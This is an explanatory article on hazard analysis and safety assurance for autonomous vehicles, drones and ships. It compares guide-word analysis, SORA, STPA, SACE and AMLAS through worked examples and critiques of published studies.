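*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) examines a smaller system, in which driverless delivery vans move around a depot between drop-off, washing, charging and loading. Sensors around the site track everything that moves, and a central computer sends each van a path ten times a second. The vans follow the path, brake for obstacles that their own sensors detect, and stop if they lose contact. Staff can stop them from a dashboard or with emergency buttons.

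Pandey and colleagues apply four guide words to each function: loss, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. They list eight causes of a collision with a pedestrian:

- loss of the van's obstacle detection
- loss of its brakes
- unintended acceleration
- loss of the radio link
- an intermittent radio link
- loss of the depot's sensors
- faulty prediction by the central computer
- an emergency stop that doesn't work

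The study then varies speed, which is either low (below 10 mph) or high (10–25 mph), and pedestrian access to the vehicle area, which is either restricted or unrestricted. It gives final levels for three of the four combinations but not the classes behind them. The classes below are a reconstruction, and they reproduce the published level in all nine cases.

| What fails | High speed, open access | High speed, restricted access | Low speed, restricted access |
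|---|---|---|---|
| Depot sensors | S3 + E4 + C2 = 9: C | S3 + E2 + C2 = 7: A | S2 + E2 + C2 = 6: QM |
| Speed control (unintended acceleration) | S3 + E4 + C2 = 9: C | S3 + E2 + C2 = 7: A | S3 + E2 + C2 = 7: A |
| Van's obstacle detection | S3 + E4 + C1 = 8: B | S3 + E2 + C1 = 6: QM | S2 + E2 + C1 = 5: QM |

Restricting access lowers exposure by two classes, and driving slowly lowers severity by one. Unintended acceleration stays at A even in the slow mode, probably because the fault itself makes the van go fast. Pandey and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with slow vans and restricted access. They give no levels for slow vans where people walk freely, but for the depot sensors the same classes would give S2 + E4 + C2 = 8, or B. By that estimate, restricting access reduces risk more than driving slowly does.

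The study also contains mistakes that a reviewer should catch. For example, it rates the loss of obstacle detection B instead of C because the van's automatic emergency braking makes the event partly controllable. But the emergency braking depends on a signal from the obstacle detection, so it would fail too. Without emergency braking, the event would rate at least a C.

Another mistake is in the rule that a van must stop after three seconds without contact. The study says that a van at 15 mph travels 10 metres in that time, which is the range of its sensors, but it actually travels 20 metres. The list of hazards also omits steering failure, although the vans steer themselves. Applying the guide words systematically should have identified this hazard, since a van that turns more sharply than intended could hit someone beside its path.

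### Drones: rating the flight

The usual method for drones, the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), rates an operation rather than the hazards of a product, as a HARA does, so the same drone can get different results in different places. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published edition 2.5 in 2024. Under SORA, assessors treat all malfunctions as ways of losing control of the operation and consider who would then be in danger, so they don't have to rate each malfunction separately.

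The operator first works out a *ground risk class* from the drone's size, its maximum speed and the density of people below. Mitigations such as a parachute can lower this class. The operator then finds the *air risk class*, from a to d, which reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. The two classes together determine a *specific assurance and integrity level*, or SAIL, from I to VI.

| Final ground risk class | Air risk a | Air risk b | Air risk c | Air risk d |
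|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or lower | I | II | IV | VI |
| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Suppose a drone less than a metre across, with a top speed below 25 m/s, inspects a bridge in a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre. Its ground risk class is 5, which a parachute backed by good enough evidence lowers to 4. Its air risk class is c because it flies below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace over a built-up area. Together, these two classes give SAIL IV.

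The result would also be IV without the parachute, because air risk class c sets a minimum of IV. If the operator can convince the authority that few aircraft fly there, the air risk class drops to b, and the parachute then lowers the level from IV to III. The same drone over a closed-off rural quarry would be in ground risk class 1 and air risk class b, which gives SAIL II.

The SAIL determines what the operator must show about crew training, maintenance, procedures and the drone's design, and how strong the evidence must be. The operator also has to show that the drone is unlikely to stray into neighbouring areas where the risk is higher.

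SORA is easier to repeat than a HARA, because two operators with the same drone and the same population map should get the same ground risk class. But SORA's fixed tables don't help find an unusual fault in a particular drone, so the drone's designers still need something like guide words.

### A ship with safety and security on one list

An attacker can cause many of the same events as a fault. Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues therefore listed attacks and faults together in *A novel risk assessment process* (2021), which covers a proposed crewless version of a 50-metre inland barge, supervised from a remote control centre. For each function of the ship in each phase of a voyage, they asked what would happen if the output was missing, wrong or late. They used prompts such as "hijack" and "damage" for physical security, and "steal", "switch off" and "falsify" for cyberattacks. They also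 considered who might attack, from hooligans to states.

This produced 89 hazards, which experts cut to 83 by removing duplicates and irrelevant entries. Cyberattacks could cause 74 of them, and accidents or faults could cause 65. Separate safety and security teams would have analyzed many of the same hazards twice, and could have proposed conflicting remedies.

Twelve experts attended the workshop where each hazard was scored for frequency and severity. Both scales are logarithmic, so each extra point represents roughly ten times the frequency or ten times the harm. Adding the scores therefore amounts to multiplying frequency by severity. Bolbot and colleagues then added a margin for uncertainty based on how much the experts' scores varied, with a minimum of one point where the technology was largely unproven.

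Adding the margin changed which hazard ranked first. Loss of thrust had the highest plain score, 8.3, and rose to 8.8 with its margin, but failure to recognise the ship's surroundings rose from 8.0 to 9.0. Adding a margin is a sensible way to count lack of knowledge against a design. After the experts considered protective measures such as backup thrusters and better sensors, loss of thrust fell to 5.9 and failure to recognise the surroundings to 7.6. Only eight people took part in the second workshop, so some of the improvement may come from the change of participants.

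The scoring also has a weakness, because a hazard that would hurt nobody can rank highly for the damage it would do to reputation. Each score adds the highest frequency among the accidental, security and cyber causes to the highest severity among injury, pollution, cost and damage to reputation. A team concerned with safety should rank injuries separately.

### How far to trust the scores

Experts can disagree widely. The uncertainty margin of 0.5 for loss of thrust is an average standard error. If all twelve experts scored the hazard, their scores typically differed from the average by about 1.7 points, or a factor of about 50. The true spread may be smaller, because some experts skipped some hazards. The margin shrinks as more experts take part, even if they disagree just as much, so with 48 experts and the same spread it would be 0.25.

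Training seems to help engineers agree. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,000 industrial HARA cases about vehicles that accelerate unintentionally. After a calibration exercise, two safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed about 90% of the time. (Language models did much worse at the ratings.) But the engineers were reviewing existing analyses of a single kind of malfunction, so the 90% figure is weak evidence that two teams would agree if they each wrote an analysis from scratch.

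Vague class boundaries account for some of the disagreement. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that exposure class E2 means "a few times a year" and E3 means "once a month or more often", so it is unclear where six times a year belongs. Analysts can also measure exposure by how often a situation occurs or by how long it lasts, and the choice can change the class.

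Broad classes can reverse the true order of two risks. In an example that Krisper takes from earlier critics of risk matrices, one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. A US military risk matrix ranks the weekly leak higher, although the more frequent leak loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week.

Companies also have a financial reason to choose the lower class. Krisper estimates that going from ASIL D to C halves the development effort, and *Deriving a representative variant* quotes a warning that pressure to cut costs pushes the industry towards lower levels and can make ratings inconsistent. One safeguard is to raise each doubtful class by one and see whether the level changes. For example, Stolte and colleagues gave E2 to the chance of a vehicle stopping on the hard shoulder in front of the lorry with a person between them. Obstacles of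 some kind appear there about once a week, so a critic might prefer E3. That would raise the total from 5 to 6, which is still QM, so the choice doesn't affect the level. If one debatable class lowers the level from D to C, the rating deserves an independent review.

Krisper would replace risk matrices with numerical ranges for probabilities and losses. This makes uncertainty visible and is better where data exist. For a new system, though, the ranges would come from the same experts and might be just as wide.

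Missing a hazard is a more serious problem than scoring one wrongly, because a wrongly scored hazard at least stays on the list. None of these studies measured how many hazards its analysts had missed. NHTSA's analysts say that their list of 153 malfunctions is not exhaustive and depends on their judgement. Stolte and colleagues used experts, some with ten or more years' experience, who still needed several rounds to agree on a result for a lorry with very limited functions. They warn that relying on expert knowledge alone may miss scenarios.

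Two teams can roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by working separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, which suggests that it finds about half of all hazards, so the total is about 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are missing. The estimate is too low if some hazards are hard for everyone to find, or if both teams overlook the same kind of hazard. Koopman and Widen note that under ISO 26262, something is a hazard only if a malfunction causes it. Two teams that follow the standard could therefore agree on every entry and still leave out a van that doesn't recognise a crouching worker even though its sensors and software work as designed.

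## How are hazards found when every component works as designed?

A van can fail to recognise a crouching worker even when none of its components is faulty. Nouri (2024), in *Accelerating the Design Phase*, describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian after another vehicle had thrown the person into its path, and reports that investigators attributed the accident to neither a hardware nor a software failure. The car's software had detected the pedestrian and predicted that the neighbouring vehicle might hit them, but it did not predict that either would enter the robotaxi's lane. After the impact, it registered the pedestrian at the side of the car, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was.

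An engineer could reasonably call misjudging a person's position a software fault. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, acknowledges that such weaknesses could be classed as faults, but handles them separately because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and is used to find departures from it. The robotaxi was following its design, so there was no departure to find.

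### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

ISO gives three typical causes of harm without a fault. The system may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly, its algorithms may handle variations in weather or sensor input badly, or it may make a decision that people nearby don't expect. The underlying weakness is called a *functional insufficiency*. It can be in the specification, as in the 2021 ISO draft's example of a car that can't handle an uncommon road sign because nobody specified what it should do. It can also be in performance, as when a camera loses contrast in low sun.

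An insufficiency does no harm until a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance, sets off the hazardous behaviour. The van's inability to detect crouching people is the insufficiency, and a worker kneeling in its path to tie a shoelace is the triggering condition. Foreseeable misuse also counts. The draft's examples include a person who unintentionally blocks a sensor by opening a door and a driver who stops paying attention when they should be supervising. The standard excludes deliberate tricks, such as using a fake hand to fool a steering-wheel sensor. ISO also excludes cyberattacks, but includes remote operation and assistance where they can lead to a hazard.

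*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process for finding these hazards. The team assessing the vehicle lists hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle, including behaviours outside its operational design domain. It drops a behaviour only if every resulting hazard is either harmless or generally controllable. For example, automatic emergency braking may brake for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver behind can't always avoid a collision, which can injure people, so this behaviour stays on the list. The team then searches for insufficiencies and triggers that could cause it.

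This filter is much stricter than the integrity levels of ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) points out that a perception module can need only ordinary quality management under ISO 26262 and still miss objects on the road. The depot study gave its vans' obstacle detection that rating for sites with restricted access. The rating concerned the loss of the detector, so it does not measure how well a working detector recognises a kneeling person.

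If the team finds an unacceptable weakness, it can improve the system, restrict where or when the system operates, hand control to someone else, or make misuse harder. The team then repeats the analysis because the specification has changed.

### Shrinking the unsafe areas

ISO 21448 also sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet by whether its makers know about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four resulting areas and explain that the aim is to reduce the risk in the two hazardous ones. The last column of the table below gives typical work for each area.

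| Area | Scenarios | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Repeats tests to check that new versions still cope |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Changes or restricts the system until the risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Searches by analysis, simulation, trials and monitoring in service |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Nothing specific, though searches will turn some of these up |

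*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of the search. It turns triggers such as clutter and narrow passages into simulated layouts, runs a system's navigation software through each one, and flags any layout in which the system breaks a safety limit at any moment. A flagged layout moves from area 3 to area 2, and to area 1 once engineers have dealt with it. The search can find new circumstances that lead to harm, but only for kinds of harm that an existing limit covers. For example, a robot that parks in front of a fire exit will pass if no limit mentions fire exits.

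Nobody can list the scenarios in area 3, because describing one makes it known. There are also far too many combinations of street features to work through them all. The realistic goal, according to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, is to make encounters with further unknown and unsafe scenarios sufficiently unlikely.

Makers can measure progress towards that goal without knowing what is in the area. Betschinske and colleagues work through ISO's example for emergency braking, in which the system may brake without cause no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. A test team can count false braking without having foreseen any of its causes. It can also estimate what share of future hazardous events will be of kinds nobody has seen yet. If trials produce 200 hazardous events, of which 14 are of a kind that occurred only once, a standard statistical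 estimate of that share is 14/200, or 7%. This holds only if conditions in service resemble those in the trials, and if the team recognises a hazardous event even when nobody gets hurt.

### STPA, worked through on a depot van

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding hazards without starting from malfunctions. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) treats safety as a problem of control, in which accidents happen when the design, staff and organisation fail to keep the system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part breaks. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer switches off the landing thrusters in mid-air because vibration from the unfolding legs produces a touchdown signal.

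The method has four steps, illustrated below with an invented example. A driverless van carries parcels around a depot. When it meets an object it can't classify, it stops and sends a picture to a remote supervisor who looks after ten vans. The supervisor can give the van permission to proceed, which lasts until the supervisor withdraws it.

**Losses and hazards.** The team first agrees which losses it wants to prevent. Here they are injury to people and missed deliveries. It then names the hazards, assuming the worst surroundings. The handbook advises having no more than about seven to ten, and none that mentions a component, since "brake failure" is a cause and would narrow the search too soon. The depot has two:

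- H-1: a moving van comes too close to a person or another vehicle.
- H-2: a stationary van blocks an emergency exit.

Turning each hazard round gives a constraint, such as "a moving van must keep a safe distance from people and vehicles".

Next, the team draws the **control structure**, which shows who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. The depot manager sets procedures and staffing, the supervisor gives and withdraws permission, and the van's computer steers and brakes. Pictures and status reports travel the other way. The drawing can already expose a gap; in this depot, the supervisor gets no signal when the van has passed the object.

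**Unsafe control actions.** The team then asks when each command would lead to a hazard. The handbook gives four ways this can happen. The team must state the context for each unsafe control action, because a command such as permission to proceed is safe most of the time.

| How the command is unsafe | Permission to proceed | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor withholds it while the van blocks an exit and its path is clear | H-2 | The supervisor must clear a blocked exit within a set time |
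| Given | The supervisor gives it while a person is in the van's path | H-1 | The supervisor must not give it until the path is clear of people |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The supervisor gives it before another van has left a shared aisle | H-1 | The supervisor must wait until the aisle is free |
| Stopped too soon or lasts too long | The supervisor leaves it in force after the van has passed the object | H-1 | Permission must end once the van has passed the object |

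According to the handbook, these four types are provably complete, but they cover only the ways to mistime or misuse a command. Analysts still have to identify the contexts and can overlook one.

Finally, the team develops **loss scenarios** by working backwards from each unsafe command to find out why it might occur. For example, a supervisor might give a van permission while a person is in its path. The van stops for a cardboard box and sends a still picture. The supervisor is busy with another van and opens the picture 20 seconds later, when someone walking at 1.4 metres a second could have covered 28 metres. A worker is now kneeling behind the box. The supervisor, who has cleared thirty boxes that day, sees another one and gives permission. The van's software treats this as confirmation that the object is harmless and stops braking for it.

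The camera, the radio link and the brakes all work, and the supervisor follows the procedure, so the remedies concern the design of the whole system. The van could send live video, reject any permission based on a picture more than two seconds old, and keep braking for people whatever the supervisor has approved. The manager could give each supervisor fewer vans.

The team must also consider correct commands that the system carries out badly. For instance, the supervisor withdraws permission, but a delayed copy of the earlier approval then arrives and the van sets off again.

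In a guide-word analysis of the same van, analysts would ask what happens if the radio link is lost, the picture is missing or the brakes respond too weakly. All eight causes of a pedestrian collision in the depot study were failures of this sort. Analysts can easily miss the kneeling worker this way because every function meets its specification. An experienced team might still think of the worker, particularly if it applied guide words to the supervisor's decisions as well as to the equipment. With STPA, analysts don't have to rely on insight, because the method requires them to ask in what context a correctly transmitted command would be dangerous.

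STPA also requires analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even if there is a backup system, because in the worst case the backup won't work. This rule guards against the depot study's mistake of counting on emergency braking.

### How SACE examines each decision

The York guidance, SACE, concentrates on decisions the system makes by itself. Hawkins and colleagues break each operating scenario into steps and separate *understanding points* from *decision points*. At an understanding point the system needs the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is in its path, and at a decision point it chooses what to do. The team then considers each combination of the true state of the world, the state the system has registered and the available options, as it did for the box in the delivery robot's path.

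One object and four options give 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations, a few of which are impossible. Three objects give 8 × 8 × 4 = 256, so a team has to choose which facts matter to each decision.

The table can expose a bad decision that follows from correct information. In one of the guidance's examples, an automatic insulin pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar has risen but keeps the infusion rate unchanged, which is dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues describe this as a *hazardous scenario* with three parts: the task (monitoring blood sugar), the state of the world (the level rises) and the decision (keep the same rate). They leave out what the pump registered because that is only a possible cause. The scenario therefore covers both a pump that misreads the level and one that reads it correctly, and the safety requirement has to deal with both.

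They also ask what could make the outcome worse, such as a wet floor that lengthens a robot's braking distance.

The dragging crash shows a weakness of the yes-or-no format. The software had classed the pedestrian as an unknown object, so the answer to "Is there an object near the car?" would still have been yes, both in the world and in the software, but the software had the object in the wrong place. A team using SACE would have to think beforehand of a separate question about position. STPA also depends on the analysts' imagination, but its list of causes includes correct information that the controller misinterprets, which at least prompts them to consider this kind of error.

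### RL-STPA: when the controller is a trained network

STPA needs identifiable commands, which some controllers lack. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The result is a *policy*, often a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor commands. Such a network has no separate obstacle-avoidance module that an analyst could put in a diagram.

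In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) get round this by dividing the mission instead of the controller. They split the flight of a simulated delivery drone in a forest into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then treat "avoid the obstacle" as the control action and apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to it. To find out why avoidance fails, they run the policy under disturbances and use the failures to change the rewards and the training conditions.

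After 20 million training steps, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 test flights in calm air. It also succeeded every time in wind of 2.25 m/s, but its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees in calm air, the rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most failures to the fourth type of unsafe action, which here means an avoidance manoeuvre of the wrong strength.

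The study concludes that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s (16 km/h, a gentle breeze). Its own results don't support this, because one flight in 20 failed in that wind. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%, at the usual 95% confidence. In calm air, the drone also came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. Coming too close is the first hazard on the study's list, and in a worst-case method a hazard counts even when the drone hits nothing.

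It is also unclear how much STPA contributed, because most people testing a drone would try it in wind, and the study has no comparison with an ordinary test programme. Senczyszyn and colleagues added training in stronger wind and a penalty for passing too close, but left the results for a later paper. Until those results appear, the useful part is the procedure for linking a failed flight to a named hazard. The researchers acknowledge that this procedure finds correlations between conditions and failures, but not the causes inside the network, and can miss rare cases.

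### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson, who developed STPA, says controlled studies show it finds more causes than older techniques. Qi, Dong and colleagues are more cautious in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), calling it "arguably more effective" for complex systems.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) with two standard methods. *Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts with the ways each part can fail and works up to the consequences. *Fault tree analysis* (FTA) starts with an accident and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. Three groups of seven students used each method once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system.

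| | STPA | FMEA | FTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of software safety requirements found | 44% | 33% | 23% |
| Share of requirement types found | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time | 116 minutes | 94 minutes | 88 minutes |

The STPA groups took 23% longer than the FMEA groups and found 36% more requirements, so the extra time was productive. Each session lasted two hours, so the STPA groups may have run out of time.

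These results support only tentative conclusions. The shares in the first row add up to 100%, so they appear to be each method's portion of everything the students wrote down. They don't show how many requirements all three methods missed, or whether the additional ones mattered. The categories in the second row came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which probably favours STPA. Each average comes from only three group reports by people with little experience of safety analysis.

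Case studies differ on whether STPA finds hazards that other methods miss. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe one by Leveson and others on aircraft wheel brakes, in which STPA identified hazards that the standard aviation process had left out, especially ones involving software and people. But in the NHTSA study of lane centring, STPA and guide words produced nearly the same hazards for the whole vehicle. This would be expected if STPA's advantage lies mainly in finding causes. For example, two teams may both list a van hitting a worker as a hazard, while only one identifies the old photograph as a possible cause.

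The quality of the analysis also depends on the analyst. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

### Ranking the results without probabilities

STPA produces a long list of results but little guidance on where to start. According to the handbook, teams can easily rank the results by the losses they trace back to. This separates injuries from missed deliveries, but as Nouri explains, STPA normally has a single safety loss, "loss of life or injury", and doesn't grade severity. In the depot, three of the four unsafe commands lead to H-1 and so to the same loss, which means they get equal priority whether they could cause a bruised shin or a death.

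Leaving out probabilities is reasonable when nobody can estimate them. There are no failure statistics for a supervisor approving an old picture in a depot that hasn't opened, and a made-up number could push a serious scenario to the bottom of the list. But a team with limited time will still rank the scenarios, and without a stated method it will probably favour the ones that are easiest to fix.

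*STPA Guide*, which Berger wrote for the Finnish research centre VTT, offers optional extensions and covers the *risk priority number*, a score from FMEA that combines ratings for severity, frequency and the chance of detecting the problem. Using this score brings back the guesswork that STPA avoids. Analysts also have no failure rate to look up for a missed detection by a healthy sensor.

It is better to use STPA to find the scenarios and other methods to rank them. ISO 21448 includes guidance on applying STPA, and the standard's acceptance criteria provide the missing threshold. The depot team could first rate severity, which is fairly easy to judge because it depends mostly on the van's speed and weight. It could then run trials to measure how often supervisors approve a picture that is more than two seconds old, and use that figure instead of a guess.

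## How does the hazard analysis shape the design, including parts that learn from data?

After ranking its hazards, a team turns each one into *safety requirements*, properties the design must have to prevent or limit the hazard. The requirements give engineers something specific to build and test, such as a braking distance or a limit on errors. For example, when a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian in time, the camera, the software and the brakes all affect the outcome.

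### From the crossing to the brakes

Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start with the rule that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing, and derive from it requirements for the software that detects objects. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the software must identify the people on or near the crossing, miss each of them in no more than one image in five, and place them within 50 cm of their true position. It may miss a person in a single image because the software that receives its results ignores changes that last for only one image.

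They also give their reasons, so a reviewer can check them. They assume that comfortable braking slows the car by 20 km/h every second, and conclude that a car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop. At that rate it would stop in three seconds at an average of 30 km/h, so it would need only 25 metres. This braking is also nearly as hard as that assumed for the driver behind the roadworks lorry, so it would hardly be comfortable. Fifty metres is still a sensible requirement, because the other 25 give the car 1.5 seconds to detect the person and react.

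The table below divides the 50 metres between the parts of the car. The detection limits and the camera's frame rate come from Gauerhof and colleagues, and the other figures are invented.

| Part | Safety requirement | Distance used at 60 km/h | How engineers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Show a pedestrian 50 m away, in 30 images a second | – | Test images in rain, glare and shade |
| Perception software | Recognise the pedestrian within 0.5 s, within the limits on misses and position | 8.3 m | Recorded and simulated crossings |
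| Planning software | Order braking within 0.2 s | 3.3 m | Timed runs on the car's own computer |
| Brakes | Respond within 0.3 s, then slow the car by 4.2 m/s² on a damp road | 38.3 m | Track tests |

The team can trace each requirement to the rule for the whole car and to a check. This *traceability* helps most when something changes. If the perception software turns out to need a full second, the car travels another 8.3 metres before braking, so the brakes must slow it at 5.6 m/s². The team could instead limit the car to 50 km/h, and 3.3 m/s² would be enough.

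Hawkins and colleagues ask for a written explanation of why the requirements at each level preserve the intent of the level above, because a link between two requirements doesn't prove that the lower one is sufficient.

### SACE's eight stages

The York guidance, SACE, organises this work into eight stages. The right-hand column applies them to the crossing.

| Stage | Result for the crossing |
|---|---|
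| 1. Operating context | British roads in daylight, with people crossing only at the crossing |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | The car approaches an occupied crossing and decides to carry on |
| 3. Safe operating concept | The car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing |
| 4. Safety requirements | Times, distances and error limits for each part |
| 5. Design assurance | A choice of sensors, software and brakes, with reasons |
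| 6. Hazardous failures | New dangers that this choice creates, and remedies |
| 7. Operation outside the context | What the car does if darkness falls |
| 8. Verification | Evidence that the car meets its requirements |

Each stage also produces part of the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough. At any stage, the team may need to return to an earlier one. SACE covers only work before release and excludes the detailed requirements for individual components.

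The stage 3 requirements describe behaviour that an outsider could observe and don't mention components, so designers can still choose how to meet them. This stage can also set tighter limits for a damaged system. For example, a passenger shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed might be allowed to drive slowly to a safe place using its short-range sensors.

The team repeats stages 4 to 6 for the whole vehicle, then for each subsystem, and so on down to parts that are ready to build. Each time, the team sets requirements, proposes a design, has someone independent review it, and looks for new ways the design could fail. If a fix changes the design, the team has to look for new failures again.

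### A failure that the design introduces

The methods for this search depend on how much of the design exists. Guide words work before anyone has chosen the parts. Hawkins and colleagues adapt them for perception, for instance by adding "erroneous but credible" for wrong information that looks right. Once the parts are known, the team can use failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees.

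In one of the guidance's examples, a shuttle's cameras work badly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to the footpath. Suppose the designers of the car at the crossing have the same problem and add a laser scanner. Both sensors sit behind windows that get dirty, so the designers add a washer with one pump for both windows. The FMEA entry for the pump would read roughly: the pump fails, both windows stay dirty, and neither sensor detects the pedestrian. The laser scanner was supposed to protect against failures of the cameras, but a pump failure can disable both.

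A fault tree shows how much this matters. Its top event, "the car fails to brake for a pedestrian", happens if the brakes fail *or* neither sensor detects the person. Neither sensor detects the person if both miss for separate reasons *or* the pump has failed and both windows are dirty. Analysts multiply the probabilities of independent events joined by "and", and can add those of rare events joined by "or".

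Suppose each sensor independently misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the pump failure blinds both sensors in one encounter in 50,000, and the brakes fail in one encounter in two million.

| Failures per million encounters | Two sensors, one pump | Three sensors, one pump | Two sensors, a pump each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors miss for separate reasons | 1 | 0.001 | 1.04 |
| Shared pump fails | 20 | 20 | – |
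| Brakes fail | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 21.5 | 20.5 | 1.54 |

A third sensor reduces the total by only 5%, while a second pump reduces it by 93%. The 93% figure is too high if both pumps can freeze on the same night. Hawkins and colleagues warn that identical components share the same weaknesses, and that real diversity is particularly hard to achieve in software. For example, two neural networks trained on the same photographs may well miss the same pedestrian.

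### Why a learned part is hard to specify

Engineers cannot describe everything a pedestrian might look like in an image, so they cannot specify pedestrian detection as completely as they can specify a brake. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) contrasts pedestrian detection with the requirement to "detect obstacles within 10 meters", which engineers can define precisely and program by conventional means. It proposes that teams first ask whether they need a learned component, and use a programmed one for any requirement they can fully specify. At the crossing, a programmed check could stop the car for any solid object in its lane, leaving the learned part to recognise someone about to step off the kerb. However, the programmed check would also stop the car unnecessarily for an empty cardboard box.

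According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely in all its functions. Developers build learned components with methods very different from those in conventional standards, so they need a different kind of safety argument.

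*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way to build a safety case for machine learning components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps in more detail.

| Step | What the team does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Decides which of the system's safety requirements the learned part must meet, and where | Descriptions of the part, the system and the setting |
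| Requirements | Turns these into measurable limits on performance and robustness | The limits, with results from expert review or simulation |
| Data | Specifies, collects and checks the data | Reasons for the data requirements, a collection log and validation results |
| Training | Builds candidate models and selects one | A log of design choices, and internal test results |
| Verification | Has independent testers try the model on data its developers never used | Test results and a justification of the test data |
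| Deployment | Installs the model on the real hardware and tests the whole system | A log of assumptions and the results of integration tests |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the steps with a detector for stop signs. It must find the sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 metres of one, and report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of images. If the camera takes 30 images a second, the 1% limit allows a false detection about every three seconds, so the planning software can't rely on a single image when deciding whether to brake.

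The team then combines misses, false detections and position errors into a single score, *mean average precision*, which must be at least 0.90. A single score is convenient for training, but two detectors with equal scores can miss different numbers of signs. Paterson and colleagues accept that the team must show that reaching the required score guarantees the original limits are met, and they list which precise measures to use as an open question.

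The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The stop-sign example lists six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. The team can leave out impossible combinations and create synthetic images for rare ones, but then has to show that these images are realistic enough.

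In the last step, the team repeats the tests on the car's computer, even if the model has passed every earlier test, because that computer may need a compressed version of the model that stores its numbers less precisely.

### What a complete case looks like

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a simulator. The simulated setting is a country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for such a simple setting, the case has 34 parts, from requirements to test logs.

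SMIRK's requirements are narrower for the learned component than for the whole system. The system must brake if it is about to hit a pedestrian, but the learned component only has to recognise upright pedestrians. Only the system requirement covers someone who has fallen in the road.

Another mismatch concerns repeated misses. The specification requires at least 99% of five-image sequences to contain no more than one missed detection, so at most 1% may fail, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. In the independent tests, 2.3% of sequences failed. Borg and colleagues report this as a pass, although it would fail the original requirement. Traceability makes such a mistake easy to find, but only if somebody compares the two limits.

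The tests also show why teams can't treat misses in successive images as independent events in a fault tree. The neural network alone missed the pedestrian in 0.14% of images where the pedestrian was within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about one in 50,000 five-image sequences would contain two or more. In fact, one in 760 did, about 70 times as many. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a network that misses someone in one will often miss them in the next.

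In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK applied full braking at the first possible moment every time, but still hit two people who started 15 and 20 metres away. It couldn't have braked any earlier or harder, so a better detector wouldn't have prevented these collisions, though a lower driving speed might have.

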